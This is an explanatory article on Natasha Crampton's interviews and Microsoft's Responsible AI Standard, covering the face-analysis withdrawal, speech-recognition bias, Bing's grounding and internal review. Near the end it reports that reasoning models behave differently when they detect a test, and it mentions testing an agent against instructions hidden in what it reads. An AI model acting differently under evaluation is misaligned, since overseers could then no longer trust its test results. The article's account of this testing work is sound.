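# Natasha Crampton's Interviews on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

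## Who Natasha Crampton is and what the Responsible AI Standard requires

Natasha Crampton is a lawyer from Auckland, New Zealand, and Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules for designing, testing and releasing AI systems, called the Responsible AI Standard, and reviews the cases those rules single out. Microsoft wrote a first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a second in June 2022. Crampton has been explaining the company's approach in interviews and talks since about 2020. Because her own office wrote the Standard, her account of it is best checked against the text.

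Crampton practised at the New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson before joining Microsoft, according to LawFuel's *The Visionary New Zealand Lawyer Leading Microsoft's Ethical AI Revolution*. At Microsoft she was lead counsel to the Aether Committee, a research-led advisory group on responsible AI that the company set up in 2017, and then established the Office of Responsible AI, according to her UN Global Compact speaker biography. Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference, dates her present role from 2019. She also joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in her personal capacity. She still held the Microsoft post on 1 September 2026, when she signed an article on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog under that title.

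The job has two halves, as she put it in *I'm an attorney who became Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer*, a first-person article that the aggregator Briefly excerpted. One half is internal: working with engineering, sales and research teams so that they uphold the company's principles. The other is external, and consists of contributing to the debate about new laws and norms. Her interviews belong to the external half, and Microsoft itself ran or hosted several of them:

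- About 2019–20: Microsoft's AI Business School podcast, soon after the Office of Responsible AI began work. Run by Microsoft.
- 2020: a talk on European plans for AI regulation, at Microsoft's innovation centre in Brussels. Microsoft's venue; the trade publication Information Age covered it.
- Early 2023: Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, questions and answers from a visit to the UK. Run by Microsoft.
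- 15 March 2023: Microsoft's *Building responsibility into the future of AI* (2023), an episode of the TechTalk series. Run by Microsoft.
- About 2023: an interview with the New Zealand Herald, which LawFuel summarised. Independent.
- After ChatGPT's release in late 2022: American Purpose's *Natasha Crampton on Building Responsible AI*, a podcast with Charles Lane. Run by the magazine.
- Undated: a "Calling Home" interview with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. Independent.
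- 15 July 2026: Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026), an interview by Pascale Davies that also took in data centres. Independent.

### From principles to requirements

Before Microsoft had detailed rules for AI, it had six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. These principles gave engineers little direction in their daily work. The introduction to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) describes a "policy gap" in which law had not caught up with AI and product teams needed concrete guidance in the meantime.

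The Standard fills that gap by dividing each principle into between one and five goals, 17 in all. Each goal has a scope, and most have numbered requirements that teams must meet. A1.2, for example, is the second requirement under the first accountability goal. For many of the goals, Microsoft also recommends optional tools and practices, such as Fairlearn, a Python toolkit for measuring and reducing differences in how a system performs for different groups, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

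| Principle | Goals | Systems in scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control | All |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | T2: all. T1: systems that inform decisions by or about people. T3: systems that pass for human or produce realistic media |
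| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | F1: systems that might serve some groups worse, where Microsoft can fix it. F2: systems that affect who gets such things as credit, jobs, housing or healthcare. F3: systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | All |
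| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security | Wherever Microsoft's privacy standard or security policy applies |
| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility | Wherever Microsoft's accessibility standards apply |

Nine of the 17 goals apply to every AI system that Microsoft builds. Whether the other eight apply depends on what the system does or on whether another company policy covers it.

### One system's path through the Standard

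Suppose a Microsoft team wants to sell a face-matching service and expects banks to use it to confirm loan applicants' identities. This hypothetical case combines two examples that Crampton used in Brussels in 2020.

The team begins with an Impact Assessment, a document that records the system's intended uses, the people it affects and the harm it could do. The team typically starts it while still defining the product, and needs all the required approvals before development begins (A1.1 and A1.2). Many of the other goals contribute to the same document. For each intended use, the team explains how the system will solve the problem (A3.1). It identifies the people who will oversee the system, the bank staff who will act on its output and the applicants it affects (A5.1 and T1.1). It also lists demographic groups that might get worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors,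 such as older women with dark skin (F1.1; the example is not Microsoft's). Finally, it assesses how a false match or a false rejection would affect each of these people (RS2.1).

While filling in the assessment, the team checks whether the service falls under a Restricted Use or a Sensitive Use. The Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits on Restricted Uses, which the requirements mention but don't list. If the service falls under one, the team records this and follows the limits (A2.1). A Sensitive Use is one that could deny someone an important service, cause serious harm or infringe human rights. The team must report it to the Office and meet any extra requirements that result from the Office's review (A2.2).

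Crampton described the three kinds of Sensitive Use in the Brussels talk, Information Age reported. Her example of the first was the loan applicant, whose application fails because a system misidentifies them. The second kind covers physical, psychological or material harm, and she pointed to safety-critical uses in general. The third concerns human rights, in which she included privacy along with freedom of speech and assembly. Her example was a city-wide surveillance project in a country with a weak human rights record. In both of her specific examples, the problem comes more from where the system is used than from the algorithm. Face-matching software might raise none of the three concerns when it unlocks a laptop, but it clearly raises some at a bank or on a city's street cameras.

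The team then sets Responsible Release Criteria, which are performance and error targets for its own system. It defines the problem, picks performance metrics and types of error, and sets a target for each (A3.3). For fairness, it documents any minimum level of performance for all groups and the largest acceptable difference between groups (F1.4). In an invented example, the team might require the service to recognise at least 98% of genuine applicants in every group, with a gap of no more than one percentage point between the best-served group and the worst. If tests showed 99.2% for one group and 97.5% for another, the second group would be below the minimum and the 1.7-point gap would exceed the limit.

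At that point the team has to reconsider the design, including the training data and the algorithm, and consult its attorney on how to handle trade-offs (F1.6). It also documents any "justifiable factors" that account for a remaining shortfall (F1.7). Microsoft gives the example of image resolution in facial recognition. If some of the shortfall remains after these steps, the team tells customers which groups it affects (F1.9).

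Besides testing accuracy, the team uses a near-release version of the system to check whether its overseers can do their job in realistic conditions (A5.4 and A5.6). Overseers need to know when to override the system and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output (A5.2). A bank clerk accepting every "no match" without checking it would be a failure under this goal, even if the matcher performed well.

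Because outside customers will build on the service, the team must publish a Transparency Note that describes what the service can and cannot do. The note covers intended uses, limitations, settings that affect performance, evidence of accuracy, and how far that evidence applies to uses the team did not evaluate (T2.2).

After release, the team monitors the service and gives customers and the public a way to report problems (RS3.1). It needs a plan for unforeseen failures, including how long it would take to roll back the whole system or switch off a feature everywhere (RS2.3). It keeps repeating many of the pre-release evaluations (RS3.5). At least once a year, it reviews the Impact Assessment, the Sensitive and Restricted Use checks and the customer documentation (A1.3, A2.3 and T2.3). It reviews the Impact Assessment sooner if the system gets a new intended use or moves to a new release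 stage.

### What the Standard leaves to Microsoft

These requirements are more demanding than a statement of principles, and many are specific enough for an auditor to check. But Microsoft makes nearly all of the important judgements itself, including what the targets should be. The Standard sets no error rate, minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. If the target in the example above had been 90% instead of 98%, the team would still have complied, provided its reviewers agreed.

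There is a decent argument for not setting a single numerical limit. The same rules cover every AI system Microsoft makes, and an error rate that is fine for photo captions would be alarming for loan applications. Any limit strict enough for loan applications would block many harmless products. But an outsider learns little from hearing that a product met its Responsible Release Criteria without also seeing the criteria.

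Missing a target does not automatically stop a release, either. Under A5.7, on human oversight, a team that falls short consults the reviewers from its Impact Assessment and, for a Sensitive Use, the Office of Responsible AI. Together they write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". T1.6 has the same wording for systems that inform decisions about people. RS1.8, on reliability, is a bit firmer. A team that cannot meet its criteria has to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. When a Sensitive Use carries extra quality requirements that the system cannot meet, the Office decides how to proceed (RS3.4). It could refuse, but the same requirement also provides for documenting changes to the criteria.

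A1.2 makes development wait for approval at the start, while the later controls depend on judgement. This may be less lax than it sounds, because if teams set their own targets and a miss automatically blocked release, they would have an obvious reason to set easy ones. A documented plan at least leaves room for ambitious targets. Whether this works in practice depends on how often reviewers say no, which can't be determined from the text.

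Three of the goals, PS1, PS2 and I1, only commit Microsoft to following its Privacy Standard, Security Policy and Accessibility Standards, and add no requirements for AI. Those older and more detailed policies may do the job better, but a reader of the Standard learns almost nothing about what Microsoft requires on two of its six principles.

The public version of the Standard does not require an outside audit. Reviewers come from Microsoft's own compliance process, and unresolved problems go up to the Office of Responsible AI (RS3.9). The public version also does not require teams to publish their Impact Assessments or the reviewers' decisions, although some of this information reaches customers through the Transparency Note.

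Outsiders do examine some of Microsoft's AI work in other ways. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the Microsoft post she signed on 1 September, Crampton cites certification of products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot against ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Certifiers check whether a company has working processes for governing AI, not whether a particular face matcher is accurate enough for a bank.

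### The 2026 rewrite

The 2022 text of the Standard is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company added to it for a few years without replacing it. In 2023 Microsoft wrote requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on newer features such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. In February 2025 it also introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy on advanced models whose misuse could threaten national security or public safety. In the year before the 2026 report, Microsoft "re-engineered" the Standard itself.

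The new version is organized differently. A Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, for the platform services on which customers build, and for finished applications. A Deployer Chapter, the Standard's first, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft adopts for its employees or makes available to the public. The Developer Chapter has core requirements that always apply and scenario requirements that apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models or agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy). Microsoft can revise the scenario requirements as the technology changes. According to the web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the rewrite also incorporates policies that used to be separate.

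One of the substantive changes is a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversations in which a system remembers the user from one session to the next. Teams have to use techniques that prevent the system from acting like a person and set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The 2022 text has nothing as specific. T3 requires Microsoft to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this does little to help someone who already knows that and has become attached to it anyway.

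The Deployer Chapter seems stricter on Restricted Uses than the old A2.1 because it bars any deployment in a restricted category. The Sensitive Use test has changed little since the Brussels talk. Microsoft now defines the first kind of Sensitive Use more broadly, as a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. It defines the second more narrowly, as significant physical or psychological injury, and leaves out the material harm that Crampton mentioned in 2020. The third still concerns human rights, and the example is still surveillance, namely computer vision in public spaces that could restrict freedom of assembly.

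More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rewrite, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for it. Microsoft does not appear to have published the new text, so the 2022 version seems to be the last one whose individual requirements outsiders can read. This makes it hard to tell whether teams still set their own release criteria. Microsoft's disclosures about what happens when a team falls short suggest continuity with the 2022 version. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team that cannot remove a risk documents what remains and its reasons for proceeding.

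## The facial analysis and speech recognition decisions behind the 2022 Standard

Microsoft published the Standard on 21 June 2022 and announced the same day that it would withdraw some of its face analysis tools and restrict others. Crampton explained these decisions in a post on Microsoft's blog and in an interview with Kashmir Hill of the New York Times. Hill's article, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (2022), also appeared in Jordan News (2022). Both accounts refer to a 2020 study in which Microsoft's speech recognition made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft presented the face analysis decision as an application of the Standard, but it wrote the speech recognition rule after the problem had emerged.

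### Emotion, gender and age

Azure Face is a cloud service that analyses pictures sent by customers' software. Until June 2022 it could guess a person's gender and age, describe their smile, hair, facial hair and makeup, and label their expression as anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness or surprise. Microsoft retired all these features for general use. Sarah Bird, a product manager in its Azure AI unit, set out the timetable for this in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

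| Feature | New customers | Existing customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup | No access from 21 June 2022 | Access until 30 June 2023 |
| Face recognition (matching a face to a person) | Must apply from 21 June 2022 | Need approval by 30 June 2023 |
| Face detection (finding a face, its angle, blur, glasses) | Open | Open |

The retired features live on in Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes the world to people with visual impairments.

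Crampton's first argument against the emotion tool, as she told Hill, was that the way people express themselves varies greatly by culture, place and individual. A model that has learned what anger looks like in one population may therefore misread another. She then questioned whether an expression is a reliable sign of someone's inner state at all. In her post, she adds that experts do not agree on what an emotion is. She presents the withdrawal as a matter of fitness for purpose, goal A3 of the Standard, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve.

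More varied training data might fix the first problem, but it would not fix the second. A model could detect every scowl and still be wrong about who is angry. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, co-author of a 2019 review of the evidence, drew this distinction in comments to The Verge that the Association for Psychological Science excerpted. Without an agreed definition, testers also have no correct answers to count errors against, so it is hard to see how a team could set the error targets that A3.3 calls for.

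When the evidence does not support an intended use, A3.7 gives the team three options. The team can stop advertising the use and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. Microsoft chose to discontinue the emotion tool for general customers. But A3.7 sets no deadline, and existing customers could keep using a tool of doubtful validity for another year.

The concern about identifying hair and makeup, which are plainly visible in an image, was misuse. Bird warned in the post that customers could use such attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Fortune reported that companies had already used this kind of technology to monitor job applicants during interviews. Crampton told Hill that the tools for identifying age, gender and other attributes could help interpret images for blind people, but that Microsoft thought it problematic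 to offer them to everyone.

She gave a separate reason for dropping the gender classifier, which was that it was binary, "and that's not consistent with our values." She could also have cited accuracy. Popular Science's *Why Microsoft is rolling back its AI-powered facial analysis tech* cites an MIT Media Lab study of classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The worst of them got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time, while none had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Better data could narrow that gap, but it wouldn't resolve her objection to a binary classifier.

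The Seeing AI exception is consistent with the misuse argument, because Microsoft controls the app, but it is hard to reconcile with the validity argument. If a face is poor evidence of emotion, it is equally poor when the listener is blind. Telling a blind user that someone is smiling seems fine, but telling them that the person is happy raises Crampton's original objection. Bird's post applies the exception to the retired features as a group, without excluding emotion.

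### What the withdrawal cost Microsoft

In 2019, AI Now, a research centre at New York University, called on regulators to ban emotion recognition, Gizmodo noted. Microsoft Research had listed *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (2021) among its publications nearly a year before the withdrawal. The Standard was therefore at most one of several reasons for the withdrawal. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the decision and told Gizmodo that it reflected the technology's "scientific disrepute".

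Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave Hill a less flattering explanation. He thought companies might be backing away from face analysis because people react to it more viscerally than to other dubious AI, and because some of these systems earn little for now. He expected companies to keep targeted advertising, which he also considers invasive, because it is a "cash cow". Microsoft could not say how many users the retired features had, so outsiders can't tell how much business it gave up.

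Narayanan's explanation fits what happened. Microsoft dropped the features of uncertain commercial value and kept face recognition, which Uber was using to check drivers against their ID photos. But applying goal A3 would have led to much the same outcome. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so testers can measure how often the software is right. The withdrawal therefore shows that Microsoft was willing to apply A3 to a product already on sale, but not that it would do so at significant cost.

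The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2022), a New York privacy group, welcomed the withdrawal and called on Microsoft to also stop selling the Domain Awareness System (DAS), policing software that the company had developed with the New York Police Department since 2008. The department was due to spend another $31.4 million on it in 2020 alone. The group's director, Albert Fox Cahn, said the system raised exactly the same concerns as emotion recognition, "only the DAS is profitable." The comparison is a bit loose, because the Standard's case against emotion recognition was that it doesn't work, and Fox Cahn's complaint about the police system is mainly about civil rights. His complaint would therefore belong more under Sensitive Use review than under A3.

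Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab also wondered whether Microsoft had picked "an easy win". McStay (2022), *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, points out that the withdrawal covered only Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotion, Crampton's post promised careful analysis, which is much weaker than a promise to stop. McStay cited a 2020 Microsoft patent for scoring meetings partly by participants' expressions and physiological states, and AffectiveSpotlight, which picks out expressive audience members for the speaker on a video call. He wanted a company-wide halt, with a possible exception for avatars that copy a user's expression without labelling or recording it. He also suspected that the draft EU AI Act, which in its final form bans some emotion recognition, influenced the timing.

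Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told NBC News, in remarks that Nordot carried, that even reliable emotion recognition would not be justified by its reliability alone. Her objection is more basic than the fitness-for-purpose argument. If better science made the tool valid, A3 would no longer rule it out, and Microsoft would have to rely on its Sensitive Use review or on the privacy concerns that Crampton's post also mentions.

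### Face recognition, synthetic voices and the police

Microsoft borrowed its controls for face recognition from Custom Neural Voice, a product that takes a sample of someone's speech and produces a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical. An author could use it to narrate an audiobook in a language they don't speak, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate them. Crampton wrote that a review of the technology, including the Sensitive Uses process, led Microsoft to restrict who could buy it, define acceptable uses in advance, and add technical checks that the speaker was taking part. Hill reported that speakers had to confirm their permission in a series of steps and that the recordings carried detectable watermarks.

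This case is better evidence for Microsoft's internal review than the emotion case because, by Crampton's account, the review changed how the company sold a product with obvious commercial uses, such as a talking Bugs Bunny for AT&T. The evidence is still her own account, though, and the post doesn't say what the team had wanted to release before the review.

Microsoft then applied similar limits to face recognition. Customers had to be working directly with a Microsoft account team, choose from a set of approved uses and accept technical controls. In TechTarget's *Microsoft reins in AI facial and voice recognition tech*, Forrester analyst Merritt Maxim described the changes as "kind of taking a time out" and noted that Microsoft had not stopped developing the technology. The restrictions have lasted, at least on paper. An unofficial copy of Microsoft's list of limited-access services from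 April 2026 still includes face matching and the professional version of Custom Neural Voice.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights. By 2022, Washington and Massachusetts had passed laws requiring, among other things, judicial oversight of police use. Crampton told Hill that Microsoft had considered selling to police in states with such laws and had decided against it, but that this could change as the law changed.

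Four years later, it had not. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the Face service, in a copy from June 2026, bars the use of face recognition "by or for" a US police department. Customers must agree to this in Microsoft's online portal when they set up the service. According to Quartz, Microsoft also added a police ban in 2024 to the code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models.

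The ban is narrower outside the United States. No police force anywhere may use the Face service for real-time identification on mobile cameras, such as an officer's body camera, in uncontrolled settings. But Microsoft permits some law enforcement uses:

- helping to prosecute or defend a suspect who has already been caught, if the suspect is an adult, the authorities have specifically approved the use and the courts are independent
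- responding to an imminent danger of death or serious injury
- identifying missing people, the dead and victims of crime

Searching for an unknown suspect in an ordinary investigation is not on the list. The note also refers to "state or local police" in the US, which leaves it unclear whether the ban extends to federal agencies such as the FBI. The US ban predates the second version of the Standard by two years, so it provides little evidence about that version's force.

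### The speech recognition study

The speech case began with an outside study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina. The white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. That left 2,141 clips from each group, or 19.8 hours of audio.

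The researchers compared each machine transcript with a human one and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a system gets ten words wrong in a 100-word passage, misses three and inserts two, its error rate is 15%. Microsoft's average error rate was 15% for white speakers and 27% for Black speakers. Those were the best overall results of the five companies. Apple had the worst, at 23% and 45%.

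The racial gap appeared to come from how the systems process sound. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words Black speakers used, and publicly available language models predicted Black speakers' word sequences slightly better than white speakers'. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English.

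Crampton told Hill that it is "a bit misleading" to treat race as what determines how someone speaks, because many factors affect language. The study partly supports her. Across the five systems, the median error rate was 38% in Princeville but 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18%. Speakers in Rochester also used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English. With only 13 speakers there, this evidence is suggestive at best. Whatever the cause, Black customers on average got a worse product, which is the kind of difference goal F1 is meant to catch.

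### The same gap under goal F1

The actual gap between groups was 12 percentage points. If Microsoft's speech team had been working under the 2022 Standard and had set a maximum gap of, say, five points, the system would have missed the target.

The team would then go through the same steps as the face-matching team: redesign, explanation and disclosure to customers (F1.6, F1.7 and F1.9). The study's findings suggest that the redesign would need recordings of more varied speech. The Standard gives background noise as an example of a justifiable factor in speech recognition.

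Two choices in this process matter a lot. One is whether the limit is absolute or relative, as F1.4 allows either. If a redesign cut the error rates to 10% and 6%, the gap would be four points and the system would pass the absolute limit. But Black speakers would still get about 1.7 times as many errors, hardly better than the original 1.8, so the system would fail a relative limit of 1.25.

The other is what counts as justifiable. Bird's post describes a similar problem in face recognition, where some errors that looked like unfairness came from dark or blurry images. It also notes that poor images can be concentrated in particular demographic groups. Image quality can therefore explain a gap without making it fair. The same is true of dialect, and nothing in the wording of F1.7 prevents a speech team from listing it as a factor.

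Microsoft based these rules on its actual response, and Crampton wrote in her post that the Standard "records the pattern we followed". She also wrote that the company's testing before release had not accounted well enough for the diversity of speech. Microsoft hired a University of Washington sociolinguist, whom Hill's article does not name, and set out to collect more data. The sociolinguist's advice went beyond demographics and region to the difference between formal and informal speech.

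The choice of groups to test matters as much as the target. Alicia Beckford Wassink, a linguist at the same university, tested Microsoft's service on 16 speakers from Washington State and presented the results in Wassink (2021), *Uneven success*. Her team counted 1.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for African Americans, 6.3 for Native American speakers from the Yakama community, and 6.6 for Mexican Americans. Each group had only three to six people, so these figures are rough. Still, a team that tested only Black and white speakers, as the 2020 study did, would have missed the two groups with the most errors. Under F1.1, teams are supposed to identify the groups at risk in the places where they will sell a product, which could have led them to test these two groups.

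Crampton's post says that Microsoft sought to narrow the gap, but it gives no error rates from after the work began.

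## Generative AI and how Microsoft's internal review has worked in practice

Microsoft received a new large language model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, around the time it published the Standard. A large language model learns to write text by training on huge amounts of it. Microsoft planned to combine this one with web search, and the result was the new Bing, which answered questions in conversation. The Standard's methods were awkward to apply to Bing because people can ask a chatbot about anything, whereas a face matcher does one job and testers can count how often it fails.

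Crampton described the preparations in the UK question-and-answer piece that Microsoft ran in early 2023. A group of testers first probed the raw model to find out what it could and couldn't do. Microsoft then considered what harm the model might cause in a search engine and developed ways to measure it. One of the main problems was hallucination, where a model makes up facts. By November, she said, the company had worked out how to measure such problems and reduce them over time.

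These steps are close to what goal A3 requires. But A3.3 also calls for a team to set error targets, and Crampton gave neither a target for hallucinations nor a measured rate. Microsoft did not formalise its specific requirements for generative AI until 2023, after this testing, just as its rules for speech recognition came after the product work.

### Grounding Bing's answers

Microsoft mainly addressed hallucination through grounding. Bing finds high-ranking web pages for the user's question, the model bases its answer on them, and the user gets links to check it. An answer counts as grounded if its input sources support its claims. Those sources are the search results, Bing's own store of fact-checked information and, in chat, the recent conversation.

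Checking whether an answer is grounded is a better way to catch invented claims than to establish that the answer is true. Suppose someone asks when a museum closes, and the top page lists 5 p.m. An answer of 5 p.m. is grounded. If the model adds that entry is free on Sundays, and that isn't in any source, that claim is ungrounded. But if the page is out of date and the museum now closes at 4 p.m., the answer of 5 p.m. is wrong and still counts as grounded. Bing's ranking makes this less likely by giving weight to credibility and freshness. Counting the conversation as a source is harder to defend as a check on accuracy, because if a user wrongly insists that the museum closes at 8 p.m., that statement counts as support for the wrong answer.

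Crampton also said that Microsoft expected new problems once people started using Bing. The company started with a small group of users and added safeguards as it learned from them. That is sensible for a product nobody can test exhaustively, though it means the first users are helping to test it. Crampton did not say what problems came up.

Grounding changes the system around the model without changing the model itself. American Purpose lists a related idea among the topics of her podcast with Charles Lane: using system design to remove structural biases from AI. In the UK piece, she said Microsoft had also built a safety system for some of its OpenAI-based products so customers would not have to develop their own from scratch.

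### People who can step in

Crampton described a different safeguard in an undated interview with Tony Maciulis, which GZERO Media's *Scared of rogue AI?* summarises. She said her team works to keep humans in the decision-making loop, ready to step in if the technology starts behaving in unintended ways. The interview is part of Global Stage, a series that Microsoft sponsors.

Goal A5 requires the team to put a human in the loop and to test whether overseers can do their job in realistic conditions. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for a user of Microsoft 365, shows why this testing matters. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that Cowork needs the user's explicit approval for every action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. The overseer is therefore the user,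 who may already have approved many emails that morning.

Before release, the team tested whether Cowork avoided harmful output, stuck to its task and resisted attacks, including instructions hidden in the material it reads. The case study mentions no test of whether users notice a bad email before they approve it. The 2022 version of A5 would call for such a test, although the rewritten Standard may word the duty differently. Users may miss bad emails. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft cites its own researchers' finding that knowledge workers who use AI for a task report less critical thinking.

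### Staffing and the Ethics and Society layoff

Crampton's fullest account of the organisation behind the review is in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, a post she wrote for Microsoft in May 2023. The Responsible AI Council sits at the top. Its chairs are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to whom Crampton reports, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The Council brings together the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and senior business leaders accountable for putting the rules into practice. Below it, each core business group has leaders for responsible AI and a network of "champions" who help product teams day to day.

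Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the rest, it was a core part of a wider job. She said the company needed to hire more people and move more of its existing staff to full-time work on responsible AI.

Her post partly responded to bad press. In March, Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, written for the newsletter Platformer, that the company had dismissed its entire Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Current and former employees told them that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to keep product design closely tied to its AI principles. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and Microsoft said its overall investment in this work was growing.

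The team had once been much larger, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's account, which Mackie (2023) summarised in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*. Platformer reported that Microsoft first dispersed members across the company, then eliminated what was left of the team. It gave the main cause as pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. In a statement to Platformer, Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that the product teams now had people accountable for applying the principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*).

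Crampton made the same argument in more detail, writing that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service and moved some Ethics and Society staff into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. In her view, a single team or discipline could not do the job, and Microsoft had already used the embedded model for privacy, security and accessibility.

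The seven people laid off were about 2% of the workforce Crampton counted, so the layoff by itself did little to reduce Microsoft's capacity. It also did not violate any of the Standard's 17 goals, none of which requires an ethics team. It is harder to judge who can resist pressure to ship. A specialist inside a product team can influence a design early, but probably answers to a manager with a release date. A separate team is freer to object but easier to ignore. In her reply, Crampton explained the structure but did not address the alleged pressure from Nadella and Scott.

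That omission is important because Scott co-chaired the body that oversees the review and, if Platformer's account is right, was also one of the executives pushing for speed. Crampton presents the joint leadership as a sign of commitment. A chief technology officer does have the authority to hold a product back, but he also has strong reasons not to.

### What the review counts measure

The review has grown a lot since then. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers 2024, and the 2026 report gives figures for 2025 and for the year to June 2026.

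| Activity | 2024 | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI cases that teams submitted for expert guidance | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Operations by the central AI Red Team | 67 | More than 100 in 2025 |

Sensitive Use cases are in addition to these, though some products may go through both processes. The Office of Responsible AI has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use cases since 2019, including over 450, almost a quarter of the total, between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

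The team behind these reviews also advises product groups. In 2024, demand for its advice grew notably in healthcare and the sciences. In 2025, the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give early advice on features that its formal policies might not yet cover, such as memory that persists between conversations.

Microsoft handles nearly 2,500 generative AI cases a year, or about ten every working day, and they can't all get the same scrutiny. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated process then assigns the requirements that fit its level of risk. This seems reasonable, but it makes the total hard to interpret, because a minor new feature may count the same as a new model. Microsoft also describes the same 2,500 in different places as reviews, releases it assessed, and cases that teams submitted for guidance.

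The Red Team works independently of the product teams and concentrates on the highest-risk systems. In 2024, it tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. But there were roughly 20 generative AI cases for each Red Team operation in 2024, and about 25 in the later figures. Even if one operation sometimes covered several products, most cases probably relied on the product team's own testing.

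Microsoft also uses AI models to test its systems at scale. The 2025 report describes a process in which one model simulates a hostile user and holds many conversations with the system under test. Another model labels the harmful replies, following policies written by human experts. Staff compare a set of these labels with human labels and then calculate the share of harmful replies. For example, if the labelling model flags 12 replies out of 1,000, the measured rate is 1.2%. If it detects only half of the harmful replies, the true rate is 2.4%.

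According to the 2026 report, Microsoft's own researchers found significant validity problems in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations that use one model to judge another. They also found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. A team can therefore complete every required evaluation and still misjudge its product.

Outsiders also do some of the testing. In the year the 2026 report covers, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's account of this work does not include any of the evaluators' findings.

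### Releases that the review changed

Counts show that teams use the process, but the case studies in the two reports are better evidence that it makes a difference. Several describe changes made before release.

Microsoft put the Phi models through repeated rounds of what it calls "break-fix". The team tested a model, used the failures to create new safety training data, retrained the model and tested it again. For Phi 3, several rounds cut harmful output by an average of 75%. A later model, Phi-4 Multimodal, guessed sensitive attributes from people's voices, mostly personality traits or where they came from, in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%.

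The second fix is less reliable than you would expect from the number, because the instruction works only when developers include it. Microsoft released the model openly as well as through its own platform, so developers can run their own copies without the instruction. Retraining, by contrast, changes the model that everyone downloads.

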